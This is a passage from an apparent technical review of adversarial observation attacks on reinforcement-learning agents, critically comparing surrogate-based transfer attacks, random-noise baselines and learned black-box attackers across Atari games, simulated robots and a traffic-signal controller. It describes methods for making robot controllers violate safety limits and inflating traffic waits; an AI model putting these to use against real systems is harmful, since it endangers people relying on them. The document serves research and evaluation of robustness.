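Here A and S are the past actions and observations, s is the current frame, and m is either 1 or 10. To choose the history length, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained a model for each length up to 50 steps and kept the one with the best accuracy. For single actions, the chosen length was 50 steps in CartPole, 10 in Space Invaders and 2 in Pong.

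They trained on 90% of the recordings and tested on the rest. Against DQN victims, the models predicted the following shares of actions correctly:

| Game | Next action | Next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

These high accuracies don't show that the copy responds to the current frame as the victim does. If a policy tends to hold the same action for several steps, a model that sees the past actions can often predict the next one without using the screen. Zhao and colleagues give no accuracy for a simple rule such as "repeat the last action". The CartPole result gives some reason to suspect that the copy relies on the history. A standard DQN there chooses its action from four numbers describing the current state, so it doesn't use the history, yet the search selected the longest history allowed. The attack changes only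 the current frame, and a copy that relies on the history may have a poor gradient for that frame.

Five hundred episodes is also a lot of recording. Behzadan and Hsu's largest CartPole recording had ten.

### More flipped actions, hardly less reward

During the attack, the attacker feeds the latest history into the copy and computes a gradient for the current frame. The attack does not change earlier frames that the victim has already stored. Zhao and colleagues crafted perturbations with FGSM and PGD, compared them with Gaussian noise of the same L2 norm, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The victims were trained with DQN, A2C or Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN.

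In CartPole, both gradient attacks flipped more actions than noise did, whichever algorithm had trained the victim. But the returns under crafted and random perturbations were similar in CartPole, Space Invaders and Pong. The Pong victim failed under a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.8, while the Space Invaders victim needed a norm of at least 4.0 to fail. Spread evenly over an 84 × 84 frame, these norms are about 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel.

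Zhao and colleagues call the advantage over noise marginal in their abstract but say in their conclusion that there is none. Their data fit either description, because the returns varied widely depending on when the attack began. With 20 runs per attack, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about a third of the standard deviation across runs, so a real advantage of half a standard deviation would usually go undetected.

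It is still worth asking how an attack can flip more actions without costing more reward. Suppose the victim plays perfectly when nobody interferes. The return it loses under attack is then exactly

$$V^* - V = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\max_a Q^*(s_t,a) - Q^*(s_t,\hat a_t)\right)$$

where V* is the expected discounted return of perfect play, V is the return under attack, â is the action the victim actually takes, and the average runs over the states it reaches under attack. Each flip therefore costs the gap in value between the best action and the one taken. A hundred flips with a gap of 0.01 cost about as much as one flip with a gap of 1.

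For a DQN with accurate values, that gap equals the margin that the perturbation has to close. A small perturbation can close only small margins, so the decisions that are easiest to flip are the ones that matter least. An attack designed only to change the current action does not prioritize the decisions that matter most.

Some flips have no effect on play. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, checked Pong's six actions by hand and found that they have only three effects: the paddle moves up, moves down or stays still. A well-trained DQN should give nearly equal values to two actions with the same effect. The action with the second-highest value is then often a duplicate of the chosen one, and switching to it doesn't change the paddle's movement.

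The return also cannot fall below a certain level, and random noise may already bring it close to that level. In CartPole, the copy needs 50 steps of history before it can craft a perturbation, and the victim earns a point at each step, so the attack cannot reduce the return below 50.

### Why the attack weakened as it went on

Zhao and colleagues noticed that their attacks weakened once under way. They suspect distribution shift, meaning that the copy was inaccurate in states the recordings didn't cover, though they didn't measure its accuracy during an attack. The copy also takes the action history as input, which makes this worse. Once the attack succeeds, that history contains moves the victim would never have made by itself, so the copy has to predict from a sequence unlike any in its training data.

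An attacker who wants to force one particular bad action has the further problem that a good policy rarely takes bad actions, so the recordings contain little information about what would make it take them. Random noise has neither problem because it doesn't use a model. The crafted perturbations may therefore have a clear advantage over noise at the start of an attack and lose it later, which an average over the whole episode would hide. Plotting the flip rate against time since the first perturbation would test this.

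### A perturbation with a delayed effect

Because the copy can predict ten actions, Zhao and colleagues could also try to change a later action. They perturbed a single frame, left all later frames clean, and counted how often the victim's action changed a chosen number of steps later. They used copies fitted to DQN victims to attack A2C and Rainbow victims in Space Invaders and Pong, with an infinity-norm budget of 0.3. The attack worked better on A2C than on Rainbow, and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. With budgets above 0.7, it succeeded more than 70% of the time on every victim and game.

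This is a rare test of a copy of one policy against victims from another algorithm family. Sharing a family gave the attack no visible advantage, since Rainbow descends from DQN but resisted better than A2C did. Zhao and colleagues attribute Rainbow's resistance to its greater complexity.

But a budget of 0.3 allows a change of about 76 grey levels out of 255, so the result doesn't concern small perturbations. The success measure is also easy to satisfy by accident. If any disturbance changes the course of the game, the victim will often take a different action several steps later simply because it is in a different situation. Two unrelated sequences drawn evenly from six actions differ, on average, at five steps out of six. Zhao and colleagues present the delayed effect as an advantage over random noise, but they don't discuss any noise result for this test. They do mention that the changed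 course often did little harm to the score.

### Direct attacks compared with noise

Kos and Song had reached a very different result two years earlier. They used FGSM at ε = 0.001 and 0.005 to attack an A3C policy for Pong that received 42-by-42-pixel frames. In separate tests, they added uniform noise between 0 and 0.02 or between 0 and 0.05. The weaker noise had little effect and the stronger noise severely damaged play, while FGSM succeeded with its much smaller perturbations.

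The difference in size favoured the noise. Even the weaker noise had an L2 norm more than eleven times that of FGSM at 0.001. The noise was also never negative, so it slightly brightened the whole picture, which may have caused some of the damage at 0.05.

The two studies differ mainly in the source of the gradient. Kos and Song used the victim's own network, while Zhao and colleagues used a copy trained without any examples of the victim responding to a perturbation. The two results are therefore compatible. But Zhao and colleagues also wrote that previous researchers' attacks only marginally outperform noise, which Kos and Song's result contradicts for direct attacks on Pong. Because Zhao and colleagues didn't run a direct attack on their own victims, it is unclear whether the copies had poor gradients or the victims were so fragile that any perturbation of that size would have defeated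 them.

Some evidence suggests that some victim policies were fragile. Kos and Song's A3C policy withstood noise of about 0.012 per pixel (root mean square), while the DQN policy in Zhao and colleagues' Pong test failed at about 0.01. The comparison is rough because the policies, frame sizes and kinds of noise all differed.

Kos and Song also showed that the number of perturbed frames does not reliably predict the damage. In one test, they perturbed frames only when the victim's value estimate was high, meaning that it predicted a score soon. Perturbing these frames, about 120 per episode, did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode. An attacker who has only recordings of actions doesn't know the value estimates and has to identify the important frames another way.

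### Which claims of transfer survive

The comparison with random noise matters least at the smallest budgets. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a Pong policy's return was 20.7 with random noise of ε = 0.001 and 20.6 without noise. Noise of 0.002 lowered the return in Qbert by about 4%, well within the normal variation between games. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the losses that Huang and colleagues found with transferred attacks at 0.001, so their claim of transfer between algorithms is fairly safe at that budget.

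It becomes less certain as the budget grows. In the same 2021 measurements, noise of 0.014 lowered the average return in Space Invaders from 952 to 769, although the clean scores varied by more than this drop. Chen and colleagues' Pong test used a budget of 0.15. Its comparison between copies and other surrogates is still informative because both had the same budget, but its absolute success rates are not.

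Several studies from 2025 and 2026 do include random perturbations. The table covers five that tested black-box attacks. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 800,000 queries to the victim to train a network that perturbs the camera images of simulated robots. This isn't strictly a transfer attack, but the same question applies of whether it works better than random noise.

| Study | Random comparison | Noise-trained victims | Measure of damage |
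|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues | Uniform noise | No | Task success |
| Andam and colleagues | Strongest of five kinds of noise | No | Return |
| Huang, Jin and colleagues | None in the main results | No | Return |
| Fan and colleagues | Uniform and random-sign noise | Yes | Safety cost and return |
| Saleh and colleagues | Random inflation and a constant maximum | No | Waiting time |

Comparison with random noise is also spreading in work on teams of agents. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares attacks that use the victim's own value estimates with a uniform-noise baseline. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a Gaussian-noise attack and policies trained under it. But the 2026 transfer tests on Dreamer agents and on intrusion detectors had no noise baseline.

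In experiments that include the comparison, whether transferred perturbations do more damage than random noise depends on the task. On the robot-arm tasks Can and Square, several of the perturbations that Kalra and colleagues transferred did far more damage than noise. On the easier Lift task, perturbations crafted on a different algorithm never lowered success more than seven percentage points below the noise result, except when the victim was LSTM-GMM.

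Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence that an attack that uses recordings can be much stronger than noise. Their attacker also has a matching environment, which Zhao and colleagues' attacker lacks. In simulation, the attack caused more safety violations than either kind of noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. Noise caused more in the other three, including two of the three budgets on a drone-flying task.

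They then tested it on a small wheeled robot, perturbing the 130 numbers that its policy received from the camera and motion sensors. With ε = 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under the attack and in none of five under uniform noise. The attack chooses perturbations by predicting where the surrogate's action would lead and how unsafe that would be. When Fan and colleagues used the same surrogate only to change the action as much as possible, the robot left the track in 10 of 25 runs. The difference supports the explanation of Zhao and colleagues' result given above, that changing actions is a poor substitute for causing harm. (Five noise runs are too few to show that the simpler attack beat noise.)

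The SEBA study does not report a result for plain noise, which would settle the comparison, but another attack it tested gives a partial answer. Square Attack, a random search guided by queries to the victim, left the return on a reaching task at 870.7, compared with 870.9 normally. Plain noise of the same size, 8 grey levels, would probably have done no better there. On a running task, however, the same search cut the return from 859 to 183, so noise might have been damaging too.

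### What a sound test needs

For a fair comparison, the random perturbation must be as large as the crafted one, and giving both the same upper limit doesn't ensure this. The L2 norm of uniform noise between −ε and ε is only about 58% of that of an FGSM perturbation with the same limit. Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm as FGSM exceeds the limit, and its largest change to any pixel of an 84 × 84 frame is typically nearly four times ε. Noise that randomly adds either +ε or −ε to each input matches FGSM in the L1, L2 and infinity norms. Andam and colleagues included both this noise and noise that drifts slowly over time, and compared their attacks with whichever kind did the most damage at each limit.

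The traffic-signal experiment shows how much the size of the perturbation can matter. When Saleh and colleagues allowed up to 20 phantom vehicles per lane, random inflation raised the average wait to 16.2 seconds. The attack built on the imitated surrogate raised it to 15.4 seconds with a limit of ten. If the random rule drew evenly between zero and its limit, it added about ten vehicles per lane on average, roughly what the surrogate's attack added when it used its full limit. The surrogate's advantage over noise at equal limits may therefore have come mostly from using the whole limit, which an attacker can do without a copy of the policy. Tests should compare such attacks with the best simple rule available as well as with noise.

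Victims trained to withstand noise make the comparison clearer, because if noise of a given size no longer harms the victim, any damage from a crafted perturbation of that size must come from its direction. On a simulated driving task, Fan and colleagues found that random perturbations caused an average of 48 unsafe steps in a 300-step episode for an ordinary victim, but at most 15 for victims trained against perturbations, including one trained on uniform noise. The crafted attack still caused 71.9 unsafe steps for the noise-trained victim, compared with 96.8 for the ordinary one. Inkawhich and colleagues' transferred attacks also damaged Atari agents trained on noise. Noise-trained victims are a demanding test because training on noise can also protect against crafted perturbations, as Kos and Song found when they retrained their Pong policy.

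The experiment also needs several independently trained victims and copies, because repeated episodes with one pair measure only the variation between games. To claim that an attack is no better than noise, researchers must show that the difference between them is small, which takes more data than failing to detect a difference. Saleh and colleagues ran this kind of test on two versions of their surrogate attack, whose average waits differed by 1.5 seconds or less. Even with 16 traffic seeds, they couldn't establish that the true difference was under two seconds.

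Researchers should report both flipped actions and lost return for the transferred attack, for noise and for a direct attack on the same victims. Flips between actions with the same effect shouldn't count. If a transferred attack flips no more actions than noise, the problem is probably the copy's gradient. If it flips many more but reduces return no more than noise does, it is probably changing decisions that don't matter. The direct attack shows how much damage was possible at a given budget, and testing a range of budgets avoids relying on one at which everything fails.

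None of the five studies in the table meets all of these conditions. Fan and colleagues come closest, but they tested only one noise-trained victim per task and did not report how far each perturbation moved the victim's actions.

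## How good the surrogate has to be

Attacks can transfer to a policy from a surrogate that doesn't play the same game or see everything the policy sees. Researchers have tested deliberately incomplete surrogates. Some predict the next screen instead of choosing a move, and one copy of a traffic controller reads only a quarter of the controller's input. A surrogate for a robot controller can also learn from recordings of a different controller.

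### Eavesdropping without access to the game

Inkawhich and colleagues studied an attacker who can alter what the victim observes but can't run the environment. Their example is a vehicle that sends camera images over a wireless network to a server, which sends steering commands back over a separate channel. If encryption protects the commands, the attacker may be able to read and change the images but not see the actions. The rewards may be hidden too. For each combination of signals, they trained a surrogate on whatever the attacker could overhear:

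| What the attacker sees besides observations | Surrogate | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Imitator | The victim's next action |
| Rewards | Value estimator | The discounted reward the victim goes on to collect |
| Nothing | Frame predictor | The next screen |

The attacker trains the imitator by ordinary behaviour cloning. The value estimator is trained to predict the discounted sum of rewards that followed each observation, computed after the episode ends. A DQN estimates nearly the same quantity, and PPO trains a policy to increase it, so the on-screen objects that affect the estimator's output should also affect the victim's. The frame predictor must predict where the victim's paddle will be in the next frame, which amounts to predicting the victim's move.

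FGSM needs a correct answer to push away from. For the imitator, this is its own most probable action. For the two networks that predict numbers, taking the output f(x) itself as the correct answer gives an error of zero and no gradient to follow. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore added a small constant c, so that the target is y = f(x) + c. With a squared error and y held fixed, the gradient is

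$$\nabla_x \left(f(x)-y\right)^2 = -2c\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

If c is positive, raising this loss lowers the output. The attack on the value estimator thus makes the position look worse than it is, and the attack on the frame predictor makes the predicted screen darker. In Pong, where the ball and paddles are bright, this probably hides them.

Neither attack aims at an action, so both work only if the same pixels affect some actions' values more than others.

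The victims were noise-trained DQN and PPO agents for Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Breakout. Inkawhich and colleagues used the small network from the 2013 DQN paper for both the imitator and the value estimator, deliberately making them different from the victims' networks.

The surrogates had plenty of data. Inkawhich and colleagues recorded 100,000 observations of the victim's play, trained the surrogates on them for 30 passes in batches of 64, then recorded a new set and repeated the process until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration is one batch, they used about 5.3 million observations.

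For comparison, they attacked the victim through a retrained surrogate with the same design. They perturbed every observation, tried five perturbation budgets, and averaged the victim's reward over ten episodes.

The imitators did about as much damage as the retrained surrogate in all four games, so an attacker who can record enough of a victim's actions may not need access to the environment. The value estimators generally needed a larger budget. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that this is because rare and variable rewards make the exact return hard to predict. In a saliency map from Seaquest, the value estimator responded less to the agent's own submarine than to the surrounding objects that might bring reward, which fits a somewhat different explanation.

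The frame predictors were generally weaker than the imitators but roughly matched them in Breakout, where the current screen and the player's move fully determine the next screen. The network therefore only has to guess the move. In Pong it must also predict the opponent's paddle, and in Seaquest the fish. This difference plausibly explains the Breakout result, but the evidence comes from one game. Adding a randomly moving object to Breakout would test the explanation.

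Inkawhich and colleagues plotted these results without printing the values, so effects described as "about as much" could still differ moderately. They also ran no attack with the victim's own gradients, so their results don't show how much effect the attacks from all the surrogates lost in transfer. The imitator had a second advantage over the other two surrogates, because its attack directly targeted the victim's choice of action.

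#### Timing and repeated steps

An attacker who sees both actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. The best moments are those when the choice of action matters, but recordings show only the action that the victim took. Inkawhich and colleagues filled this gap by combining two surrogates:

1. Train a frame predictor that takes an action as an additional input.
2. For every possible action, predict the screen that would follow.
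3. Score each predicted screen with the value estimator, and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
4. If the highest and lowest probabilities differ by more than a threshold, perturb the current frame using the imitator's gradient.

This attack did much more damage than perturbing frames at random moments, but less than an attack that took both its timing and its gradients from a retrained surrogate, which had learned the value of different actions by trying them. Inkawhich and colleagues think the value estimator's noisy predictions were the limiting factor.

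They also tried an iterated version of FGSM with momentum, in which each step follows a running total of the gradients. It did no better than single-step FGSM, which they attribute to overfitting to the surrogate.

Inkawhich and colleagues conclude from these experiments that a surrogate only has to extract and use features of the input in a similar way to the victim, and that its decision boundaries don't need to be like the victim's. The frame predictor is their best evidence, since it outputs a picture and makes no decisions.

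### A copy that sees a quarter of the input

In October 2026, Saleh and colleagues tested a different kind of incomplete surrogate in their traffic-signal attack. The PPO controller reads the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in each of eight lanes, 16 numbers in all. The attacker sees only the four numbers for their own approach road, plus the light phase the controller chooses. The attacker's copy therefore learned to predict the phase with the other 12 inputs set to zero.

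This copy predicted 79% of the controller's choices correctly, compared with 99% for a copy that saw all 16 numbers. The controller changed phase at 82% of its decisions in normal traffic, so a rule that always repeated the last phase would have been right about 18% of the time. The partial copy had clearly learned something about the controller, but it made about 20 times as many errors as the full copy.

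Those errors hardly affected the attack. The table gives the average wait in seconds.

| Attack | Up to 10 phantom vehicles per lane | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random inflation | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Copy that sees one road | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Copy that sees all four roads | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always the largest allowed report, no copy | 17.5 | 28.4 |

The full copy was slightly better at the smaller budget and slightly worse at the larger one. The result also held when traffic was 20% lighter or heavier than usual. The ten-vehicle attack added roughly eight to ten seconds in each case. Even under attack, the controller did better than a fixed timetable, which produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds at this junction.

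A poor copy was enough because the attacker could only increase two numbers, and the last row shows that the attack worked without a copy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that attacks built on inaccurate copies transfer well in general. A harder test would let the attacker move all four numbers in either direction, so that the attacker would have to use the partial copy to find the right combination.

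Saleh and colleagues' comparison of methods gives little support to their argument that the copy is still useful for choosing whether to delay everyone or to shorten the attacker's own wait. With a limit of ten vehicles, the copy-based attack cut the wait on the attacker's road from 2.2 seconds to 1.7 and raised it on the other roads from 3.2 to 14.8. Random inflation produced the same pattern, with waits of 1.1 seconds on the attacker's road and 9.2 on the others. The copy did let the attacker intervene on fewer steps.

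### Learning what counts as unsafe

Robot controllers give the attacker many more directions to choose from. *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and colleagues, first published in February 2026) describes an attack on controllers trained to earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. The attacker builds three models from 20 recorded episodes and a matching environment, without knowing the safety rule or querying the victim.

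The first is an estimate ψ of the safety constraint. The attacker trains a learner policy to earn as much as the victim without incurring more cost under the current ψ. The attacker then adjusts ψ so that it assigns high cost to what the learners do and the victim avoids:

$$\psi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\psi}\; \sum_{j}\left(C_\psi(\pi_j) - C_\psi(\pi^*)\right) - R(\psi)$$

Here C_ψ is the total cost of a policy under ψ, the π_j are the learner policies so far, π* is the victim, and R is a term that discourages overfitting. In CarCircle, for example, a simulated car must not stray more than 6 units to either side. If the learner exceeds that limit for more reward and the victim doesn't, training makes ψ assign a cost to the area beyond it.

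The second model, f̂, predicts the next state from the current state and action. The third is the final learner policy, π̂, which serves as the surrogate. At each step the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \psi\left(\hat f\left(s,\ \hat\pi(s+\delta)\right)\right)$$

f̂ takes the true state s as input because the perturbation changes what the policy observes, not where the robot is. In the gradient of this expression, ψ and f̂ indicate which change of action would be dangerous. π̂ indicates which change of observation would produce that change of action, and it is the only one of the three that has to resemble the victim.

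The February version also has a theorem connecting ψ to real danger. If ψ is within ξ of the true cost everywhere, then any state-action pair that ψ scores above η has a true cost above η − ξ. But the theorem applies this bound to the perturbed observation, as if that were the robot's real state. A robot can be safe while its perturbed observation looks dangerous, so the bound needs to apply to the state the robot actually reaches.

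In the experiments, an unsafe step adds at most 1 to the cost. At the largest budget for each task, the attack raised the average cost per episode from 1.1 to 124.8 in CarCircle, from 0.1 to 256.6 in CarRun, from 0 to 256.1 in DroneRun, from 0.2 to 54.8 in DroneCircle and from 0.01 to 11.9 in a driving simulator. The victims' returns were a poor indicator of this loss of safety. The return barely changed in the driving simulator, and in DroneRun it rose from 829 to 964 as the budget increased.

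#### The wrong target and the wrong gradient

Fan and colleagues' results let us separate the effect of the surrogate's gradient from the effect of the attacker's target. In one experiment, they used the victim's own gradients but replaced ψ with a scrambled version, trained on data with the victim and learner labels shuffled. The table compares average costs at ε = 0.10.

| Task | Uniform noise | Victim's gradient, scrambled ψ | Victim's gradient, recovered ψ | Surrogate's gradient, recovered ψ |
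|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 52.8 | 100.7 | 96.8 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 49.8 | 70.2 | 58.5 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 14.9 | 68.8 | 43.2 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 83.9 | 267.1 | 65.6 |

With a scrambled target, even the victim's own gradient had limited effect, and in DroneRun it did less damage than noise. With the recovered target, the surrogate's gradient was almost as effective as the victim's in CarCircle, but in DroneRun it had only a quarter of the victim's effect and again did less damage than noise. The last column averages 50 episodes and the others 20, so small differences mean little. Results from one task are therefore not enough to tell how closely a surrogate's gradient has to match the victim's.

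A good target can partly make up for a poor gradient. On the physical robot, Fan and colleagues measured the share of steps that were unsafe or that the robot missed because it had left the track. When the attacker only tried to change the action as much as possible, replacing the victim's gradient with the surrogate's cut this share from 83.9% to 34.7%. When the attacker targeted the recovered constraint, the same replacement cut it from 81.9% to 65.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the largest change in the surrogate's action often comes from a quirk of the surrogate, while an observation that makes one policy steer off the track is more likely to do the same to another.

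Fan and colleagues also tried three simpler targets for the attacker, scores that measure only how far a state departs from the 20 recorded episodes. At ε = 0.10, the best of these reached a cost of 62.6 in CarCircle, 32.3 in CarRun and 17.8 in DroneCircle. These costs are higher than those from uniform noise in CarCircle and DroneCircle, no higher in CarRun, and well below those from the recovered constraint in all three tasks.

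#### Recordings of a different controller

The attacks didn't need recordings of the victim. Fan and colleagues built all three models from recordings of another policy trained for the same task, and tested 11 pairs of policies at three budgets each. The median attack did 1.03 times the damage of an attack built from recordings of the victim.

This seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' driving experiment, in which copies of the victim outperformed retrained surrogates. But FGSM needs a surrogate that predicts the victim's preferred action, while Fan and colleagues' attack pushes the victim towards a dangerous action, and that action is likely to be much the same for any policy on the task.

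In CarRun, another policy's recordings were even more useful. Safety violations were so rare there that the method couldn't recover the constraint from the victims' own recordings. When the attack on each of the two policies used the other's recordings, it raised the cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one policy and from 0 to 129.8 for the other.

With one victim per task, the attack beat random perturbations in 12 of 15 conditions. The wider set of victims also weakens this earlier result. Across these 33 comparisons, the attack beat random perturbations in only 19 with the victim's own recordings, and in 25 with another policy's.

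### Actions, features or gradients

Whether a small perturbation transfers depends most directly on how closely the surrogate's gradients match the target's. Matching actions and similar features help when they bring the gradients closer together, but neither guarantees this.

Matching actions are a weak constraint on a copy. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) extracted copies of classifiers that predict facts about people from census data. They made 5,000 variants of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its units. When predicting income with at most 3% of units off, no variant disagreed with its unmodified copy on more than about 10% of people. Yet between 20% and 74% of people received a different prediction from at least one variant. Many different functions can thus have similar match rates, so a match rate is weak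 evidence of how a copy behaves on any particular input. However, the variants are not independently stolen models, and Baltz and colleagues didn't attack them.

The frame predictor shows that a surrogate doesn't need to output actions. Korkmaz's perturbations from other Atari games show that it doesn't need to act like the target either, since there is no reason to expect a policy for a climbing game to act like a policy for Pong.

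"Similar features" can mean two things. It could mean that the two networks represent the input similarly in their hidden layers, and this is not necessary. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a simple proof. Suppose one network computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q. Then

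$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\varphi(x)) = w\cdot\varphi(x)$$

for every x. Both networks give the same output for every possible input, so any perturbation of the input affects them equally, however different their hidden layers look.

A change made directly to the hidden layer doesn't transfer this way. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the effect on the second network is typically only about 1/√H as large, or 4% when H is 512. Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Perturbations of the images worked almost as well on other networks, while perturbations of hidden layers seldom did.

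An attacker can still use hidden layers to design a change to the input. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised a printed patch to distort one robot policy's last hidden layer before the action output. Placing the patch near an object cut another policy's success rate from 99% to about 37%. With a random patch, the success rate was 92%. The optimised patch is 25 centimetres wide, so the perturbation isn't small. Some robot policies have related hidden layers. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a linear function of the surrogate's visual features accounted for about 65% of the variation in the victim's visual features.

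The other meaning, closer to Inkawhich and colleagues', is that the two networks respond to the same patterns in the input. An attack needs some overlap of this kind to transfer. Tramèr and colleagues imagine two models that learn from separate subsets of the input. A perturbation crafted on one model wouldn't fool the other, but a perturbation crafted on a third model that uses the whole input should fool both. The partial copy of the traffic controller had only 4 of the 16 inputs, but these included both numbers that the attacker could change.

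If two models rely on the same strong pattern, an attacker may be able to find it without a network. Tramèr and colleagues subtracted the average image of a handwritten 7 from the average image of a 3 and used the difference, scaled to an L2 norm of 4, to perturb test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99% to 43% for a deep network, and from nearly 100% to 76% for a convolutional network. An attacker with recordings of a Pong policy could similarly subtract the average observation on which the policy moves down from the average on which it moves up. Comparing this pattern with perturbations from an imitated surrogate would show how much the surrogate adds.

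Even when two networks respond to the same patterns, attacks may not transfer between them, because the networks can combine those patterns differently. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studied small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. How the features were correlated in the training data affected how similarly two networks arranged the overlaps. Attacks transferred 98% of the time when all the features were correlated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated.

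Inkawhich and colleagues' formal goal is a surrogate whose loss gradient matches the victim's up to a constant factor. The constant has to be positive, because with a negative one the perturbation would strengthen the victim's original choice.

Katzir and Elovici (2021) point out in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that a perturbation transfers only if it carries the input across one of the victim's decision boundaries. This is compatible with the frame predictor's success, because the surrogate's boundaries may look quite different elsewhere. Katzir and Elovici crafted 100 perturbations for each of 1,000 digit images and tested them on 100 classifiers that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. The share of classifiers fooled varied far more between images (a standard deviation of 0.18 overall) than between perturbations of the same image (0.02).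 If the same held for policies, some states would be easy to attack through almost any reasonable surrogate and others would be hard to attack through all of them.

No single level of surrogate quality is therefore enough for every attack. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) notes that researchers have no agreed measure of transfer, and that perturbation size may affect the scores more than the copying method does. The quality needed also depends on how many failed attempts the attacker can tolerate. Katzir and Elovici argue that an attacker who needs one particular attempt to succeed can't rely on transfer, even with full knowledge of the victim's training data and architecture. In Pong, an attacker has hundreds of attempts in every game and can use a surrogate that fails on most of them.

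## Black-box attacks that do not rely on transfer

An attacker who can run the victim and see its rewards doesn't need a copy. They can train a second policy to alter the victim's observations so that the victim earns as little reward as possible. Because they train this policy against the victim itself, the attack can't be weakened by a mismatch between a copy's gradients and the victim's. They can also train it to lower the return over the whole episode, whereas FGSM on a copy only aims to change the current action. However, the attacker needs to interact with the victim far more.

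### Learning to attack by trial and error

Russo and Proutiere describe the attacker's task as a Markov decision process of its own. The attacker sees the true state s and chooses a false observation ŝ within ε of it. The victim π acts on ŝ, so the attacker faces the transition probabilities and rewards

$$\bar P(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a), \qquad \bar r(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,r(s,a)$$

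The victim is now just part of the environment, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the attacker without the victim's weights or gradients.

This is difficult because each choice is an entire observation, which in Pong means thousands of pixel values. Russo and Proutiere avoided this by extracting four numbers from the Pong screen: the ball's two coordinates and the position of each paddle. Their attacker could shift one of these by one pixel, and only in the newest frame. After 500 games of training, it lowered a DQN victim's score from the maximum to near the minimum. The shift changes a few pixels by whole grey levels, so an ordinary 8-bit image could represent it, unlike the perturbations of 0.001 in the early Atari experiments.

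For four simpler control tasks, the attacker was trained with DDPG. In MountainCar, where a car loses a point for each step it takes to climb out of a valley, the victim's average return was −103 without an attack, −135 under a gradient attack with full access to the victim, and −163 under the learned attack with the same budget. Each attacker was trained against one victim and tested on others trained for the same task, with similar results, so learned attackers can transfer too.

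### A direct comparison with an imitated copy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested a learned attacker and an attack through an imitated copy on the same PPO victims. They built the copy as Inkawhich and colleagues had, by recording 100 episodes and training a network of the victim's design to predict the victim's actions. They then perturbed each observation to change the copy's action as much as possible. The table gives the victims' average return over 50 episodes.

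| Robot (ε) | No attack | Random noise | Copy's gradient | Victim's gradient | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 2,234 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,786 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 3,668 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,637 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

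The attacks using the copy and the victim's gradient both aimed for a large change of action, so comparing those two columns shows how much the attack lost in transfer. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah it lost nothing measurable, yet the learned attacker still did much more damage. A better copy would not have helped there, because the attack was limited by its goal of changing the current action. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the learned attacker made the robot run backwards.

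On Hopper, the attack using the copy did no better than noise. This result is slightly doubtful because the paper reports an identical mean and standard deviation for the copy-based attack on a second Hopper victim with a different kind of network.

The comparison also favours the learned attacker. For each victim, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings and reported the one that did the most damage, but they don't describe a similar search for the copy. A single training run might produce a considerably weaker attacker.

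### Robust Sarsa

Robust Sarsa, which did nearly as well as the learned attacker on Hopper and Walker2d, comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It learns how much return the victim can expect after each action, using recordings of the victim's states, actions and rewards. The training loss is

$$\sum_i \left(r_i+\gamma Q(s_{i+1},a_{i+1})-Q(s_i,a_i)\right)^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\,\approx\, a_i}\left(Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\right)^2$$

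The first sum uses the action the victim actually took next, whereas DQN would use the best available action, so Q estimates this victim's return rather than the return from perfect play. The second sum penalises Q for changing sharply when the action changes slightly. The recordings contain only the victim's own actions, so without this penalty the estimates for nearby actions could be erratic.

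During the attack, the method searches for the false observation ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)). The formula uses the true state s as the first argument because the robot remains in that state whatever the victim observes.

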